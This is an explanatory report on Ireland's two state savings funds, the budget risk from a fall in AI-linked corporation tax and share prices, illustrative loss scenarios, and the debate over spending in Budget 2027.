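The State also has two savings funds, which it set up by law in 2024:

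| | Future Ireland Fund | Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Long-term costs, such as an ageing population | Keeping public investment going in a downturn |
| Paying in | 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 | €2 billion a year until 2030 |
| Taking out | From 2041 | Up to a quarter of the fund in a bad year, plus up to €3.15 billion in total for climate and nature projects by 2030 |
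| Probable size at the end of 2026 | €15–18 billion | About €6 billion |

The two funds together hold about one year's windfall corporation tax, and the State could use very little of that money at once. A quarter of the smaller fund is only €1.5 billion. In a bad year, the government could also ask the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, to approve a smaller payment into the funds, or none. This would reduce borrowing but not the budget deficit, because the ordinary budget balance does not count payments into the funds as spending.

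In an emergency, the Dáil could change the law to allow early withdrawals from the Future Ireland Fund. The government did something similar after 2008, when it used about €20 billion from an earlier fund for future pensions to rescue the banks. But the State will still need the Future Ireland Fund for its original purpose. *State must increase spending by €265bn by 2050, Central Bank’s Makhlouf warns* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports the Governor's view that even if the fund is left untouched, it would not be enough by itself to pay for ageing, climate and housing.

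#### Borrowing to save

The government set up the funds to save corporation tax that might not last. But by June 2026 its planned surpluses had become too small to cover the payments, so it intended to borrow part of the money, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). The Council projects a €1.4 billion surplus for 2029. If the government paid €7 billion into the funds that year, it would have to find the other €5.6 billion elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Borrowing to save* (2026) reported continuing criticism of this strategy in December.

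Borrowing to save can be profitable if the investments earn more than the interest on the debt. It does not make the State safer in the way that saving tax receipts would, because the debt remains if the investments lose value.

#### How much the funds would lose if AI shares fell

The Future Ireland Fund can stay invested until 2041, so it has good reason to buy shares, which usually earn more than bonds over long periods. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council assumes that from 2026 only a tenth of the fund will be in liquid assets that reduce net debt, such as deposits and bonds. This is partly why the Council expects net debt to rise by €5 billion in 2026 despite a €9 billion surplus.

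Suppose the fund has €16 billion, and the other nine-tenths of it follows the world's share markets. US companies make up about 65 per cent of those markets, so the fund would own about €9.4 billion of US shares. If those shares fell by 30 per cent, the fund would lose €2.8 billion, or more if shares elsewhere fell too.

The loss would not increase that year's deficit, and the fund would have 15 years to recover. But if the government drew on the fund early because of a technology slump, it would have to sell when prices were low. It would also lose money on shares in Apple and Microsoft while collecting less tax from them. The fund would protect Ireland better if it held fewer shares in the companies that pay so much Irish tax, although it might earn less in good years.

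The government may need money from the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund in any year, especially a bad one, so cash and short-term bonds suit the fund better than shares.

### What different losses would do to the budget

The calculations below are illustrative, not official forecasts. They subtract lost tax revenue from the Council's August projections for each year from 2027, and assume that the government borrows to cover the loss without changing its plans. They leave out interest on the extra debt. Budget balances are in billions of euro, and net debt is a share of modified national income.

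| Annual loss of corporation tax | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Net debt in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| One very large taxpayer's profit falls by a third (€2 billion) | 6.4 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 35% |
| A taxpayer the size of Microsoft leaves (€5.6 billion) | 2.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.0 | 38% |
| Technology companies pay half as much (€7 billion) | 1.4 | −1.0 | −5.6 | −1.4 | 40% |
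| All windfall corporation tax disappears (€21–27 billion) | −12.9 | −17.0 | −20.4 | −21.1 | 54% |

The €7 billion loss assumes that technology companies' tax payments halve, and that they would otherwise pay about 35 per cent of the €39.1 billion in corporation tax that the government expects in 2027. This would be a severe outcome, since much of their profit does not depend on AI. Even so, net debt would be a smaller share of national income in 2030 than it was in 2025.

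Losing the whole windfall would be far more serious. Net debt would pass half of national income by 2030 and keep rising, and interest at 3 per cent would by then have added another €4 billion. But AI could hardly cause a loss of that size on its own. Drug makers would also have to pay much less tax, or multinationals would have to move a large part of their intellectual property out of Ireland.

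The smaller losses could also weaken the budget more than the table shows. The budget's 2026 surplus was €2.3 billion lower than the Council had projected in August. If that gap persisted, losing a taxpayer the size of Microsoft would put the budget into deficit in 2028 instead of 2029. The European Commission also expects the surplus to shrink, according to The Irish Times' *State’s budget surplus will halve by 2028 as spending outpaces revenue* (2026).

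A fall in AI shares would probably reduce revenue from other taxes as well. The Department of Finance estimated that a 10 per cent fall in US shares caused by AI would lower demand in Ireland by 1.6 per cent. If all government revenue apart from the windfall fell by the same percentage, the State would lose another €2.3 billion a year. It would also pay more in unemployment benefits.

### Budget 2027

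Simon Harris, the Minister for Finance, and Jack Chambers, the Minister for Public Expenditure, presented the 2027 budget on 6 October 2026. Its new measures came to €8.65 billion, according to *Budget 2027*, a summary by O'Neill and Linehan (2026) for the investment firm Davy. According to ThinkBusiness' *Budget 2027*, about €1.3 billion of this was for tax cuts, which leaves a little over €7.3 billion for spending.

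The government raised the income at which a single person starts to pay the 40 per cent rate of income tax from €44,000 to €46,500. It also increased the main tax credits, so an employee earning more than €46,500 will pay about €750 less income tax a year. The tax on capital gains will fall from 33 to 31 per cent, and the tax on gains from investment funds and life insurance policies from 38 to 35 per cent.

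The income tax cuts are less generous than they look. When wages rise but tax bands stay the same, people pay a larger share of their income in tax. Before the budget, the government estimated that adjusting income tax for wage growth would cost €1.2 billion, and the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council regards this adjustment as neutral. Most of the package may therefore have done little more than prevent an automatic tax increase.

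Still, the government did little to broaden the tax base. Higher social insurance rates will bring in about €450 million more in 2027, but the government will lose almost exactly as much because a VAT cut for restaurants, caterers and hairdressers, which began in mid-2026, will apply for the whole year.

The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, announced that the Future Ireland Fund would receive an extra €1 billion in 2027. He said this would bring the total to €7.5 billion, apparently meaning that year's payments into both funds (Martin (2026), in *Budget Debate*).

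On budget day, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council strongly criticised the budget, saying that the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collected in corporation tax, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026). If overruns continued, net spending (adjusted for tax changes) would grow by 9 per cent in 2026. The Council thinks the economy can sustain growth of 4.5 to 5 per cent a year, including inflation.

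In December the Council accused the government of "Jenga budgeting", after the game in which players move blocks from the lower part of a tower to the top. It said net spending had grown by an average of 10 per cent a year since 2022 (The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026)).

### The dispute over spending

Ministers and the Council agree that the government should show restraint but disagree about how much is enough. Martin said the Council was "absolutely correct" to call for restraint and to say that some of the revenue might be temporary. He said ministers had rejected many demands for permanent spending for this reason, while opposition parties were calling the budget miserly.

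#### Is spending growing too fast?

Martin argued that the government was spending more because the economy was larger. He said total spending had stayed at about 33 per cent of modified domestic demand, a measure of the Irish economy that leaves out some of the distortions caused by multinationals. On the forecasts he used, it would remain there until 2030.

The Council's figures, which cover all levels of government, are less reassuring. Spending rises from 40.2 per cent of modified national income in 2025 to 42.4 per cent in 2030. Revenue without the windfall stays close to 38 per cent, so spending accounts for most of the growth in the underlying deficit.

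Even keeping government spending at a constant share of the economy can be risky. If a boom lifts the economy by 8 per cent and the government raises spending by 8 per cent, the share does not change, but the government has to keep paying the higher wages and pensions after the boom ends.

Fast growth in government spending, including spending to help people with the cost of living, also adds to inflation. The Council used research by Central Bank economists to calculate that prices would be 1.7 per cent higher by 2030 if spending grew by 9 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent. An average household would pay about €1,000 more a year.

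#### The case for investing now

The government has a strong argument that Ireland cannot put off improving its housing and its water and electricity networks. Shortages make it harder for companies to expand and for workers to find homes, so neglecting these areas would also endanger future tax receipts. In the Westmeath Examiner's *Troy says Budget 2027 will 'reward workers' and 'support public services'* (2026), Robert Troy, a junior minister, named investment in critical infrastructure as one of the budget's aims.

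Building is also one of the safer uses of a windfall. Once a government has spent €1 billion building a reservoir, it only has to pay for maintenance. If it spends €1 billion on higher pay, it has to find the money again every year.

But capital projects made up only about €1.2 billion of the €7 billion spending increase that the government planned in July for 2027. Makhlouf also warned that it is difficult to get value for money when almost everyone already has a job. Extra money may push up builders' prices more than it increases the number of homes.

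Much of the remaining increase is hard to avoid. In August the Council estimated that keeping services at their 2026 level in 2027 and paying for the planned increase in investment would cost €8.1 billion, including €2 billion for a growing and ageing population. The estimate makes the government look less extravagant, but it also suggests that the government budgeted too little and that more overruns are likely.

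#### Have the warnings been wrong?

Corporation tax receipts have repeatedly exceeded official forecasts, and anyone who had planned for a collapse ten years ago would have been too cautious every year since. In October 2025 the government expected a surplus of €5.1 billion for 2026, and by April it expected €9.2 billion (The Irish Times, 2026). Cutting investment to prepare for a loss would have left homes unbuilt for no immediate benefit.

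This record is good evidence that forecasters have been too cautious. It is weaker evidence of how large a fall could be, because the receipts now depend on fewer companies than before. That concentration helped receipts exceed forecasts, but it could also cause them to fall short. By October, the expected surplus had already fallen from the April forecast to €6.7 billion.

Like the Council and the Central Bank, Alan Barrett of the ESRI is critical. In The Irish Times' *ESRI criticises Government for not managing public finances ‘prudently’* (2026), he says that Ireland should be weaning itself off the windfall.

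#### A budget rule and a broader tax base

EU budget rules do little to restrain Ireland. The Council estimated that net spending grew by 9.3 per cent in 2025, and the European Commission estimated 6.7 per cent, both above the agreed limit of 5.1 per cent. The Commission will not take action as long as debt stays below 60 per cent of GDP and the deficit below 3 per cent. Ireland passes both tests easily because multinationals' profits inflate its GDP and windfall tax receipts hide its underlying deficit.

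The Council wants an Irish law that would keep net spending growth in line with what the economy can sustain, except in emergencies, and set a minimum level of public investment. The minimum should appeal to ministers who want to protect housing and water projects, because governments often cut investment first in a crisis, as Ireland did after 2008.

Broadening the tax base would be harder. In May 2026 Makhlouf said the government was "just slightly too reliant" on a few companies, according to RTÉ's *Ireland too reliant on corporation tax* (2026). But replacing Microsoft's payments alone would require about 15 per cent more income tax than the State collected in 2025, or about 24 per cent more VAT. An increase of that size during a slump would take money from households when many were already losing income. The government could phase in the increase more gently while the budget is in surplus,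 but voters would have to accept higher taxes to prepare for a loss that might not happen.
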